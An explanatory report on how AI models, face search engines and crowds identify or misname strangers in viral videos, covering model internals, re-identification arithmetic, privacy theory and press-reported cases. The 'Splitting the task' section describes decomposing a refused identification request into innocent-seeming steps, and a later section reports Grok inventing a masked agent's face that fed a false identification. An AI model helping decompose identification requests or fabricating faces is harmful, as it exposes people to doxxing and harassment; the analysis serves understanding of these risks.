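# Multimodal AI Models and the Identification of Strangers in Viral Videos

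## What it takes to identify a stranger in a video

When a video of a stranger spreads online, some viewers try to identify the person by combining details in the clip with information they can look up. Sometimes they publish the person's name, address, or employer, which is doxxing if the person hasn't consented. Viewers identified people by hand before AI models could interpret images, and those models can now do parts of the work.

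In an invented example, forty seconds of phone footage show a person in a dark work jacket arguing with a cashier in a small shop. A bag strap covers half of the logo on the jacket's chest. Price labels hang behind the counter, and a bus passes the open door. Someone posts the clip with a one-word caption, and by evening two million people have watched it.

People trying to identify a stranger in a video ask where it happened, who the person is and where the person works. Comment threads tend to mix these questions together, but each needs different evidence, and a crowd can get one right and the others wrong. They have to work out the place from the room and the street, and the name from the face or something else that ties the person to a name. A jacket with a company logo seems to show the employer, but people keep jackets from old jobs, buy them second-hand, or wear a client's logo while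 working for a contractor.

Geolocation is working out where a photo or video was taken using only what it shows. The file itself rarely helps, because uploading a photo usually strips out its location data. Clearview AI, a US company that has copied billions of photos from the public web, estimated in January 2022 that 2% of them still had this data, according to the British First-tier Tribunal's ruling in *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023).

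### From an image to an answer

A vision-language model, or multimodal model, takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides their work into encoding, reasoning and decoding. Typically, an encoder cuts the picture into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. Further layers then adjust each list based on all the others, so that the numbers for a patch of dark cloth come to reflect that it is the sleeve of someone at a counter. A language model can process the resulting "visual tokens" alongside the words of a question.

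The language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If $v$ stands for the visual tokens and $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a chain of factors, one for each token:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid v) = P(w_1 \mid v) \times P(w_2 \mid v, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid v, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Each new token depends on the picture and the text so far, and the formula has no step for looking the picture up. If the model names a city for the bus, it does so because its training data linked similar buses with that city. The same holds for faces. The training data may well include thousands of captioned photos of a film star, but probably none of the person in the jacket.

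The formula also produces a fluent answer, such as the name of a city, whether or not the picture supports one. Vo warns that these models can confidently make up plausible statements. The models are also weak on fine detail, and half a logo on a distant jacket may fill only a few squares. Smaller squares preserve more detail but require more computation.

### How face search works

A face search engine ignores nearly everything a vision-language model uses. It converts a face into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists in a large collection. Clearview, which sells such searches to police and security agencies, is unusually well documented because regulators in several countries have investigated it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) describes how the company scrapes photos of faces from public web pages and converts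 each face into 512 numbers. When a customer uploads a photo, the software converts that face the same way, compares it with the stored ones and lists the matching images with links to the pages they came from. The collection held over three billion images at the time and more than 20 billion by October 2022. An estimate given to the First-tier Tribunal put its growth at 75 million images a day.

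A network $F$ turns a photo of a face into numbers that work as coordinates. Two photos of one face should be close together, and photos of different people further apart. *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (2024) states the basic matching rule. Given an unknown face $x$ and a collection of images $D$, the system finds the image $\tilde{x}$ in $D$ whose coordinates $F(\tilde{x})$ are nearest to $F(x)$, and assigns that image's identity to the stranger.

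The bare rule has an obvious flaw, which is that some image is always the nearest, even if the collection contains no photo of the person in the jacket. Clearview deals with this by setting a minimum. The First-tier Tribunal found that the system returns nothing if even the best candidate falls short, and otherwise ranks the candidates by similarity and marks each with a coloured circle, green for a very close likeness and amber for a weaker one. It leaves the customer to decide whether any of them is the same person. (These findings rest on the evidence of Clearview's own general counsel. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) overturned the ruling on the law but preserved them.)

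A face search doesn't have to return a name to help identify someone. Allyn (2023), in *'Too dangerous'*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, found that PimEyes, a face search site open to the public, shows photos from around the web, some of them of the wrong person, but no names. "We identify websites that identify images similar to the search material," its chief executive told NPR. That description is accurate, but the lack of names gives people little protection because the websites often name them. Allyn adds that getting from the results to an identity takes little detective work. Clearview likewise told the Canadian regulators that it held no information about names. The British tribunal later found that when a photo comes from a social media profile, Clearview stores the profile's name with it.

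Face search is one of two kinds of face matching, which compares faces as lists of numbers to judge whether two images show the same person. The other kind, verification, is a one-to-one comparison. Biometric Update's *The difference between biometric verification identification and authentication* gives the example of a bank confirming a customer's claimed identity. Face search is one-to-many and looks for the closest match in a large collection. A system's false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts as the same person. A rate of one in a million would be excellent for verification at a cash machine, but applied to 20 billion stored faces, it would produce around 20,000 wrong candidates.

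A vision-language model can attempt verification if someone gives it two photos. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested openly available models on this task and found that they describe a person's appearance well but often lack the precision to confirm an identity. Dataset licences kept commercial models out of the test, so the results may understate what the best models can do. Even a perfect verifier would need a second photo to compare with the first, and finding one depends on the face search engine's collection.

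### Clues other than the face

Clearview keeps no index of objects other than faces in its photos, so it can't use the jacket, the labels or the bus. A vision-language model relies mainly on these details. This is contextual identification, which means naming a person from things other than the face, such as clothing, signs, a badge, a place or an event.

*Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) points to software that recognises people across images by their clothes, their gait and what they carry, and to methods that still work after a change of clothes. Blurring a face therefore leaves other clues to a person's identity. The paper also notes that street layouts and building styles can reveal a location even though each looks harmless by itself.

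Still, nothing in the shop clip names anyone, so a name would have to come from connecting the clip to some other record. *MultiPriv* (2025), a set of privacy tests for vision-language models, calls this "identity linkage", which means deciding that scattered images, documents and context all concern one individual. A search most easily goes wrong at this step. If forty people at a firm wear the same jacket, a photo of one of them in it is very weak evidence that this is the person in the clip, although several weak clues together can quickly narrow the list of candidates.

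Geolocation also used to depend on a collection. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) describes older systems that used nearest-neighbour search to compare a new photo with a large database of photos whose locations were known. This worked for landmarks but scaled badly to the whole world. Later systems divided the Earth into cells and learned to pick the right one. Vision-language models need neither the database nor the cells, and they sometimes outperform the specialised systems. General knowledge can replace a collection for places because a city's signs, buses and road markings recur across millions of images, but a private person's face has no such public pattern to learn.

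### What web search and agents add

A model working alone has only its training and the picture. An agent, which is a model that carries out several steps itself, can also search the web and read the results, for example. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced two models, since retired, that could crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while reasoning and combine this with web search. Enlarging helps because a small detail then covers more of the squares into which the encoder divides the picture.

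*GeoVista* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent for geolocation. At each turn, the model writes down a thought, then either enlarges part of the image or searches the web. It adds the result to the record and repeats the process until it settles on an answer or runs out of turns. The researchers modelled their training examples on the way people locate a photo, picking out promising areas and then checking them against outside sources. This process lets the model check a guess, which it couldn't do if it gave a single answer straight away. If the bus in the shop clip suggests a city, the model can search for whether buses there look like that and drop the idea if they don't.

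How much web search helps depends on the picture. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without it in *Where on Earth?*. Search raised scores on street-level images rich in clues by an average of 6.5% in relative terms. It gave no reliable benefit when models had to name the country from images with fewer clues, and GPT-4o did 13.2% worse with it. Those models are now more than a year old, but the pattern makes sense because a model needs something in the image to search for. A shop interior could have many clues or few. Wang and colleagues excluded indoor rooms from their test set because such images offer almost no regional context, but the price labels and passing bus might give the invented clip more.

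An agent can also misread the image at the first step and carry the mistake forward. OpenAI conceded that a model could reach a wrong answer this way even if it used its tools correctly.

### What a video offers beyond a photo

A vision-language model processes a video largely as a series of still images. In the standard method, described in *LRCP* (2026), the encoder processes each frame as it would a single image, and the language model receives the tokens from all of them. Google's Gemini models take one frame per second by default, according to its developer guide *Video understanding*. The forty-second clip therefore becomes about forty images, and a logo that is in full view for a third of a second may fall between two of them. Some Gemini models can now select which frames and which parts of the transcript to inspect, and how closely. *Gemini Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes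 to the documentation, dates this option to 1 September 2026. Google reports that it improves quality on long videos by about 7%, but the benefit is probably smaller for viral clips, which are mostly short.

Even forty frames from a video give a model forty chances to find an identifying detail. A strap may slip, the person may turn towards the camera, or a door may open wide enough to show a street sign. In the audio, an accent can narrow down where a speaker is from, and people in an argument may name the manager they want to speak to.

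The material around the footage can also help identify the person. The caption may mention a town. The uploader's other posts may show where the uploader lives, though many viral clips reach their audience through an account that merely copied them. Two million viewers may include a former colleague or neighbour, who can identify the person in a comment without any AI. But a comment can also spread the wrong person's name, and a model that reads the thread has no sure way to distinguish correct identifications from mistaken ones.

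People online were good at locating images and identifying strangers before they had multimodal models. Qian and colleagues built their street-level location test from 503 public videos, in English and Chinese, in which people explain step by step how they located an image. After checking, the researchers kept 310 images and 861 visible clues (fewer than three per image), such as road markings, the language of signs and types of utility pole. Amateurs also identified people by their faces. In 2023 Allyn described TikTok videos, some with many millions of views, in which they used PimEyes and other search tools to name strangers, including a cameraman at a concert.

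AI mainly changes how much skill and time the work takes. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) compared how well models and people inferred twelve private attributes from posts with text and images. The people could use search engines and chatbots. Google's Gemini scored 92 on occupation and the people scored 55, and the models were far faster. However, the test used synthetic data, and knowing that someone is an electrician does not identify the firm that employs them. The time savings seem more likely to carry over to real clips than the exact scores.

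### Splitting the task

AI companies restrict some requests to identify people, and researchers test those restrictions by measuring the refusal rate, the share of test requests that a model declines. A high refusal rate on the question "who is this?" doesn't show how the model responds to requests to identify someone that take another form.

Decomposition means splitting a task that a model would refuse into steps that each look harmless. The person asking then combines the answers without the model's help.

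Splitting an identification into steps is a problem for any safeguard that checks one request at a time, because each step also has honest uses. Travellers ask what a sign means, and shoppers ask who makes a jacket. Grainge and colleagues list disaster response, navigation and geography teaching among the benefits of geolocation. *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents* (2026) names shopping, travel planning and troubleshooting as uses for agents that search from images, and warns that the same agents could be used to identify people in ways that invade their privacy. Refusing every step would block the honest uses, but a safeguard that refuses only the complete request leaves the steps available.

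Tracking everything one user asks would help against a single determined person. It would help less against a crowd, because viewers can split up the questions without planning to. One viewer might ask about the bus and another about the logo, and they can then combine the answers in the comment thread.

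## How weak clues combine to single out one person

The answers that viewers pool in a comment thread only help to identify someone if they rule other people out. Information theory measures this in bits. One bit halves the number of people who could be the stranger, two bits quarter it, and ten bits divide it by about a thousand. The US digital rights group EFF gives the formula for a single fact:

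$$\Delta S = -\log_2 \Pr(X = x)$$

Here $\Pr(X = x)$ is the probability that the fact is true of a random person, and $\Delta S$ is the number of bits the fact provides. About one person in 365 has any given birthday, so a birthday provides 8.5 bits. About one in twelve has any given star sign, so a star sign provides 3.6 bits. The world has about 8.3 billion people, and $\log_2$ of 8.3 billion is about 33, so 33 bits are enough to pick out anyone alive if every bit is right and none repeats another.

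### The shop clip in numbers

Suppose the bus in the invented clip shows that the shop is in a city of one million people, and that the person lives there. Suppose also that the visible half of the logo belongs to a firm with 500 staff in that city, half of them are of the person's sex, and one in five of those are about the right age.

| What viewers know | People left | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|
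| Nothing | 8.3 billion | 33 |
| The city | 1 million | 20 |
| The employer | 500 | 9 |
| The person's sex | 250 | 8 |
| A rough age | 50 | 5.6 |

The city provides 13 bits and the employer another 11, while sex and age together add just over 3.

*MultiPriv* treats a personal detail as posing minimal risk until someone links it to an identity. By that definition, nearly all the risk in the shop clip comes with the last 5.6 bits, although the first 27 bits made that step easy. This is also why decomposition can work.

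Rarer facts narrow the search more. EFF calculated that living in a Louisville postcode with 452 residents provided 23.8 bits of identifying information in 2007, compared with 18.2 for a Beverly Hills postcode with 21,733. If the jacket came from a family firm with six staff, the logo alone would leave fewer than 3 bits needed to identify the wearer.

The bits from different clues can't always be added together, however. Someone who already knows a person's birthday learns nothing from their star sign. Similarly, if the firm operates in only one city, viewers who have recognised its logo don't narrow the list further by recognising the bus, though the bus is still a useful check on the logo.

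### Postcode, birth date and sex

The classic result on combining weak clues comes from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000). She used 1990 census figures to estimate that 87% of the US population, or 216 million people, probably had a unique combination of five-digit postcode, sex and date of birth. The share was 53% with town instead of postcode, and 18% with county.

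Hospital data sets of the time often left out names but kept postcode, sex and birth date. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It included the same three facts alongside names and addresses, so anyone with both data sets could match a diagnosis to a voter. The city had five postcodes, which gives about 365,000 possible combinations of the three facts for only 54,805 voters. Cook estimates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that the three facts together carry about 29.7 bits of information. Singling out one US resident takes between 28 and 29 bits.

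The 87% figure is probably too high. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000, though Golle couldn't explain the difference from Sweeney's figure without more detail about her method. Even someone with a unique combination of facts may not be identified, because the searcher needs a second list that links those facts to names. Sweeney's team later tried to name 579 volunteers in a DNA project who had given all three facts, and succeeded with 241 (42%), according to *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013).

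A viral clip doesn't show a birth date, so another of Golle's results is more relevant. When the full birth date was replaced with the year of birth, only 0.2% of people had a unique combination of birth year, sex and postcode, and the median person under 50 shared all three with about 200 people. Viewers can't tell even the year of birth from a face. In the shop clip, knowing the employer has to narrow the candidates as the birth date did for Sweeney.

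### Searching a billion faces

A face match can also be measured in bits. If a system's false match rate is one in a million, a match is worth about 20 bits, which is 13 short of what it takes to single out one person in the world. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US standards institute that tests face recognition software, gives the usual model. If a system compares a face with $N$ others and each comparison has a false match rate $f$, the chance of at least one wrong match is

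$$1 - (1 - f)^N \approx N f \quad \text{when } N f \text{ is small,}$$

and the expected number of wrong matches is $Nf$ in any case. With a rate of one in a million, a search of a billion faces yields about 1,000 wrong matches. A search of 10,000 faces yields 0.01, or one wrong match in every hundred searches.

If the collection also holds the right person, and the system recognises them, the larger search returns about 1,001 candidates, one of them correct. The smaller search nearly always returns only the correct match, so knowing the location makes a face match much more reliable. Location also helps if it is learned after the search. If the billion faces were distributed like the world's population, about one in 8,300 would belong to someone in the clip's city, and an average of 0.12 of the 1,000 wrong candidates would live there.

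Not all search algorithms fit this model. According to NIST, a significant minority don't work as a series of separate comparisons, and some keep the rate of wrong matches constant as the collection grows. A single false match rate also hides large differences between demographic groups. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) cites an earlier NIST finding that these rates can differ by a factor of 10 or even 100. The closest wrong face usually belongs to someone of the same sex and origin as the person in the photo, so checking those traits after a face match removes fewer wrong candidates than the bit count for the whole population suggests.

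The bigger difficulty is that the right person may not be in the collection, in which case every match is wrong. Suppose there's a 50% chance that the person in the jacket is among the 10,000 faces. Over many such searches, about 98% of the matches would be right. If the chance is only 1%, about half would be right, even though the software and the collection haven't changed.

The similarity score is a poor guide to whether the person being searched for is in the collection. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, point out that a fixed minimum score, like the one Clearview uses, is hard to set because the right level changes as the collection grows. They looked instead at where the top candidate's other photos ranked. A wrong candidate may come first because of a beard, an expression or the lighting in one photo, and their other photos often lack that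 likeness. In one of their tests, the right person was in the collection for half the searches. When the top candidate's second photo also ranked second, that share rose to about 85%, which would still leave roughly one wrong person in seven.

Larger collections also produce more convincing lookalikes. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026), 104 students studied a face and then looked for it among six photos. In some lineups, the researchers had replaced the right person with the closest lookalike from a collection of police photos. The students picked the lookalike 8% of the time when it came from 500 photos, 9% when it came from 5,000 and 20% when it came from 24,000. With the largest collection, they picked somebody in 63% of lineups, although the right person was in none of them. They were more confident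 in these choices than with the 5,000 photos, but not significantly more confident than with the 500.

The students worked from memory, while viewers of a clip can compare two pictures side by side, which should help. But Argueta and colleagues note that real collections hold as many as 70 billion images, and lookalikes from those are likely to resemble the person much more closely.

### When one of the clues is wrong

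The table for the shop clip assumed that every clue was right. If three independent clues are each right 80% of the time, the chance that all three are right is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.512,$$

or about 51%. With five such clues it falls to 33%. Adding clues narrows the list, but it also makes it more likely that the right person has dropped off it.

A wrong clue can narrow the list as much as a right one. Suppose the person in the clip bought the jacket second-hand and has never worked for the firm. Viewers who trust the logo will still get from a million people to 500 and then to 50, and they may find someone among the 50 who looks similar. They can become confident in this wrong name because the person also lives in the right city, works for the firm and is the right sex and age. But the viewers used these facts to choose the candidates, so the facts can't also confirm the choice.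 The only new evidence is the resemblance, and someone among 50 people of similar age will often look roughly like the person in blurry footage.

Police have made a version of the same mistake. Argueta and colleagues list nine people whom US police wrongly arrested after a face search flagged them and a witness picked them out of a lineup. The witness's choice may not be independent evidence, because the software chose the suspect for looking like the culprit and the witness may only be noticing the same resemblance. Indiana now forbids such lineups unless police have other evidence against the suspect.

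Clues are better checks on each other if they come from separate sources. If two independent clues are each right 80% of the time, and there are 20 equally plausible wrong cities, a city that both clues point to is the right one more than 99% of the time, because two independent errors would rarely match. Clues in a comment thread are often not independent, since the second person to name a city may have read the first person's comment.

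### Privacy in public

Suppose every clue is right and the crowd names the right person. Other customers could see the jacket, and the firm lists its staff on its website. If all the facts were already public, it isn't obvious what the person has to complain about.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave the best-known answer in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998), where she argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting. Patients describe their symptoms to a doctor, and borrowers tell a bank what they earn. "Contextual integrity" holds when the information stays within those norms. Moving it into a setting with different norms can violate the person's privacy, even if the information was neither secret nor intimate.

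In a later paper, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and "transmission principle", the terms on which the information passes from one party to another. A few customers in the shop saw an unknown person have an argument, but after the identification, two million people know that a named employee of a named firm had it. The subject is the same, but the recipients, the type of information and the terms have changed.

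Nissenbaum also objects that facts can reveal far more in combination than they do separately. She quotes a detective novel in which a murder suspect was jogging in Central Park. Hundreds of people saw him, but he has no alibi because nobody noticed who he was. People in public have long relied on this kind of anonymity. She also borrows an example from the computer scientist Larry Hunter, who imagined neighbours pooling notes on everything they saw from their windows. Looking out of a window is harmless, but the pooled notes would amount to a profile of everyone on the street.

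The opposing view is that nobody has a privacy claim over what they showed in public. Nissenbaum calls this the "knock-down" argument and illustrates it with a person who walks through town in a red sweater. On this view, the person can't expect passers-by to look away, forget the sweater or keep quiet about it, and forcing them to would restrict their freedom. Even some defenders of privacy accept much of this. The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman, who thinks people need privacy to form a sense of self, concedes that they have no right to go unseen on a crowded street. William Parent goes further and doesn't count any fact documented in a public place as private, which would exclude a name on a staff page.

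Nissenbaum replies that the argument overlooks the limits of what people have agreed to. Shoppers accept that others will see what is in their trolley, but they haven't agreed to let anyone record it, sell it and build a profile from it. She adds that a society can limit these later uses without stopping anyone from looking, much as patents and copyright let people show their work without giving up control of it. The first reply is stronger because copyright doesn't protect facts such as a name or an employer. The harm can also be serious. A murderer traced an actress through driver records, and Congress later restricted the sale of such records.

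Still, Nissenbaum was writing mainly about companies and governments that compile databases. A viewer who posts a stranger's name is an individual speaking, and a rule against that restricts free expression more than a rule against selling shopping records. The argument from contextual integrity can show that the naming wronged someone, but not whether the law should forbid it.

Critics also doubt that the theory gives definite answers. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis describes the theory's test for new technologies. It first looks for a familiar setting that resembles the new one and asks whether the flow of information breaks the familiar setting's norms. If it does, the test then asks whether wider moral and political considerations, or the purposes of the setting, justify the flow anyway. But people can disagree about which setting to choose. Naming the person in the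 jacket might resemble neighbours gossiping about a row in a shop, or stalking. Diamantis adds that in court this vagueness would favour companies that can afford to argue for the comparison that suits them.

Norms can also shift. In *TikTok, Do Your Thing*, Gilbert, Wei and Kotut (2025) studied 60 videos in which users had filmed strangers they found attractive and asked viewers to identify them. Viewers identified 19 of the strangers. Of 1,901 comments, 883 supported the practice and 310 disapproved. That support may not make the practice acceptable, because the people in the videos have the most at stake.

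Nissenbaum anticipated this problem in 1998. If the norms were mere convention, she wrote, people would get used to surveillance and stop objecting. She therefore holds that at least some of the norms must protect something valuable in its own right. She takes one candidate from the philosopher James Rachels, who argued that people need to control who knows what about them to have different kinds of relationships. Her example, from Ferdinand Schoeman, is a woman who is active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco but keeps her sexuality private from her family and co-workers in Sacramento. Anyone on the street can see her at a march, but a viral clip that named her and her employer would reveal her sexuality to the people she kept it from.

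## Documented cases of strangers named and misnamed

Since 2023, journalists have reported many cases in which viewers named a stranger in a viral clip, and in several the name was wrong. A name can come from a face search engine, a viewer who knows the person, contextual identification or an AI model. Judging how much AI adds requires knowing which of these supplied the name, but reports often leave that out, and some headlines credit the wrong tool.

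### Names from face search

In September 2023, a TikTok account with 90,000 followers was naming strangers who had appeared in other people's viral videos. 404 Media's *The End of Privacy is a Taylor Swift Fan TikTok Account* describes how the owner ran the strangers' faces through off-the-shelf face recognition software and published their full names, social media profiles and sometimes employers. Many of the videos showed the search, so there is little doubt about where the names came from. Followers suggested some of the targets in the comments. Many TikTok creators post searches like these, the vast majority with the target's consent, but this owner didn't ask for it. One target told 404 Media that they "felt a bit violated really."

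TikTok at first took no action, telling 404 Media that the account hadn't broken its rules because it seemed to use only public information. That answer doesn't fit well with TikTok's guidelines, which Gilbert and colleagues quote in their study of strangers on the platform. The guidelines ban personal information that could expose someone to stalking or violence, even if the person has posted it themselves, though the version quoted may be newer than 2023. The account's owner deleted dozens of videos soon after 404 Media's first article, apparently by choice.

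In 2024, two Harvard students showed how a language model could do work that the account's owner had done by hand. *I-XRAY* (Nguyen and Ardayfio, 2024) describes Meta's camera glasses linked to software that could go from a stranger's face to a name, occupation, phone number and home address. The students' demo video shows them trying it on people, some of whom suspected nothing, according to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*. They withheld the code and published advice on how people can remove themselves from the databases involved, as the Harvard Library Innovation Lab notes.

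In this system, a face search engine matched the face and returned links to web pages. The language model, which did not recognise faces itself, inferred the person's name and occupation from the text of those pages, for instance by connecting a name in one article with a name in another. PimEyes leaves this work to its users, and the students credit the language model with making the whole process automatic. The demonstration shows that the combination can work, but the students give no figures on how often it found the right person or named someone else.

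Nguyen and Ardayfio also pointed out that a discreet phone photo would have been just as dangerous as the glasses. A prank video supported their point in September 2026. In *Influencers Are Using Meta's AI-Glasses to Film Manipulative Feel-Good Slop*, Wilkins (2026) describes how a TikTok creator noticed a man shopping with his partner, photographed his face with a phone and put the photo into a face search site. The site led to the man's social media accounts, which revealed that he was an aspiring novelist. The creator then walked up to him, called him by his first name and pretended to love his book. Critics call this kind of clip "joybait", meaning content that attracts views by making people feel good.

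Meta's AI glasses only filmed the conversation, though headlines blamed them. Fortune (2026) reports that privacy advocates fear such glasses may one day recognise faces themselves. The clip drew more than 60 million views and 30,000 comments, according to Tech Times UK's *Meta AI Glasses Turn a Stranger's Face Into Viral Content* (2026). Hundreds of well-wishers left comments under the man's book on a writing site, and some viewers dismissed the privacy concerns because the attention might help his career. It may well have, but he had no say in whether millions of people learned his name, and the same search would have worked just as well for someone with worse intentions.

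Some videos of this kind are advertising. In August 2026, TikTok creators promoted at least a dozen face search apps, mostly under the name "Sherlock". Williams (2026) reports in *Sherlock* that companies paid creators to recommend the apps and that users staged identifications of friends and acquaintances. The videos promised an instant and infallible answer, but paying users got a similarity percentage and some links, results that Williams describes as far from what was advertised. Williams gives no count of searches or errors, so the report is weak evidence about the apps' accuracy, but it is a better reason to distrust videos in which a face search succeeds. Even in the joybait clip, the account of the search comes from the creator, who had an interest in making it look easy.

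### Names from people who knew the stranger

In a large audience, somebody often knows the stranger already. Suppose that 500 people would recognise the person in the invented shop clip, that they live in a country of 300 million, and that the clip's two million viewers are a random sample of that country. Each of the 500 then has a one in 150 chance of having watched it, so on average about three of them have, and the chance that at least one has is

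$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{150}\right)^{500} \approx 0.96.$$

Real audiences aren't random, which probably helps the searchers. If a creator tags a video with a location, TikTok can recommend it to people nearby.

In a study presented at the 2025 Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security, Gilbert and colleagues found this kind of recognition in the "TikTok, Do Your Thing" videos of attractive strangers. Between October 2024 and January 2025, they searched TikTok for phrases that creators of such videos use and found more than 130 candidates. They kept the 60 in which the creator had recorded a stranger and tried to identify them for romantic reasons. Half of the clips ran ten seconds or less, and in 40 of the 60 the stranger didn't seem to know about the recording.

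The researchers counted 19 strangers as identified. Commenters named ten of them, creators found seven and reported back in the comments, and two people recognised themselves. The comments included a social media handle for 13 of the 19 and a full name for seven. Another 38 searches failed, and the outcome of three was unclear.

Of 235 comments about the search, 186 came from users who said they knew the stranger or were close to them, though many of these were plainly jokes. The other 49 offered advice, and some of it amounted to contextual identification. Commenters noticed uniforms and the numbers on vehicles and sports shirts, which point to an organisation that knows the stranger's name. Eleven of the videos revealed where the stranger worked.

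The count of 19 may include wrong names, because the researchers had no way to check them against official records. They counted a search as successful if a commenter who looked like the stranger claimed to be that person, or if several comments repeated one name or tagged one account. They also read the replies and looked at the accounts involved, which would catch many mistakes, but a wrong name could still have counted if several commenters confidently repeated it. The result of 19 out of 60 is also not a success rate for viral clips in general, because the sample came from keyword searches and excluded videos made to expose wrongdoing, such as a hit and run, which are the most likely to get someone fired.

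Critics rarely talked about privacy. Their most common complaint, in 144 comments, was that the creator should have behaved normally and spoken to the stranger. Another 89 questioned whether the two would make a suitable couple, with worries about the stranger's age or whether they already had a partner. Fear, disgust or comparisons to stalking appeared in 76. Only 16 raised consent, and only one of the 1,901 comments used the word "privacy". Some supporters commented purely to make TikTok's algorithm show the video to more people, which raises the chance of reaching someone who knows the stranger. The researchers could collect only about the 30 top-ranked comments for each video, so the figures leave out people who felt uneasy and scrolled past.

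### Clips that cost people their jobs

In July 2025, a camera at a concert showed a couple on the big screen who appeared to be having an affair. The Inquirer's *Phillies Karen’s identity is internet vigilantes’ latest target* reports that within the day, people online had identified them as the chief executive and the head of human resources of the same technology company. Both resigned. The article doesn't say who named them first, or how. Employees or business contacts could have recognised them without AI. A face search could also have found them, because senior executives tend to have captioned photos online.

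The same uncertainty surrounds two other correct identifications in the article. A Polish chief executive took a hat that a tennis player was handing to a child, and "internet sleuths" named him. He apologised on social media and returned the hat. At an American football stadium, someone filmed a man heckling a woman who supported the visiting team. Online searchers found that he worked for a management consulting firm. He lost his job, and the stadium banned him for life. His case shows why finding out where someone works can matter as much as finding out their name, because an employer can dismiss them.

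### Wrong names from a crowd

On 5 September 2025, a woman at a baseball game in Miami demanded a home-run ball from a father who had recovered it in the stands and given it to his nine-year-old son. Viewers knew the date and the stadium and had television footage of her, but they failed to identify her. They first settled on a woman from New Jersey, whose full name trended on X while strangers harassed her for about a day and a half. She wrote on Facebook that she hadn't been near Florida, supported a different team, and was some 20 years older than the woman in the clip.

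The crowd then identified the woman as an employee of a New Jersey school district. Blad (2025) reports in *'Phillies Karen'* that the district received dozens of calls, emails and posts demanding that it fire her. Two people filed formal harassment complaints through its website. The woman in the clip had never worked there. The district has only four schools, and its superintendent and board president know every administrator by sight, so they could tell immediately that the claim was false. A company with thousands of staff would have needed longer to check, and might have suspended somebody in the meantime.

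The district's officials worried that a dry correction would attract less attention than the rumour, so they added a joke. They wrote that anyone from their community "would obviously have caught the ball bare-handed in the first place." The post collected 14,000 reactions in two days, and callers began to congratulate the district on its sense of humour. Few private individuals could count on reaching so many people. Several other people had to deny being the woman, who was still unidentified when Blad wrote five days after the game.

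Knowing the place helped so little because sports fans travel, and the woman may not have lived there. In the shop example, the city reduced the candidates to a million on the assumption that the person was a resident. Both people misidentified as the woman were from New Jersey, which borders Philadelphia. This suggests that viewers reasoned from the Philadelphia team she seemed to support. Even if they were right about the team, millions of candidates would remain.

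Social media users can also identify the right area but name the wrong people. The Inquirer describes a 2023 video of a woman's racist rant in a Pennsylvania pizzeria. People online named three uninvolved local women and published their phone numbers and addresses. Strangers threatened the women, who feared for their safety and jobs, and local police twice told people to stop harassing them. The police later identified and charged a different woman. None of the reports on these two cases mentions an AI tool or explains how the first wrong name arose.

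### Errors by AI models

In January 2026, AI contributed directly to a misidentification after a masked US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. Bystanders' videos of the shooting spread within hours, and users of the social network X uploaded stills and asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the agent's mask. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, confirmed that Grok filled in the hidden part of the face.

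No software can recover what a mask covers, because the image contains no information about it. An image generator fills the gap with features that look plausible next to the visible ones. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital image analysis at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement "has a tendency to hallucinate facial details", so the result can be sharp but useless for recognising anyone.

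The invented face circulated with a name whose source NPR could not immediately trace, according to its article *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*. At least two men had that name, and neither had any connection to the shooting. One was the publisher of a Minnesota newspaper, which said it believed it was facing a coordinated disinformation campaign. The other owned a gun shop in Missouri and had never been to Minnesota. Strangers attacked his Facebook page, and then Meta removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal.

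Tuquero notes that the shop owner looks like the face Grok invented. Someone may have looked for a real person who matched the picture, and such a search can lead to a real man even when the face is invented, because some face is always the closest match. Or someone may have posted the name for another reason, and the resemblance made it convincing. Neither report establishes which happened, so the evidence supports blaming Grok for the face but not for the name.

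News organisations, including NPR and the Minnesota Star Tribune, soon published a different name for the agent. Officials had said publicly that a car had dragged the same agent the previous June, and the details matched a federal court filing that named him. This contextual identification relied on two good sources and didn't require seeing the face behind the agent's mask.

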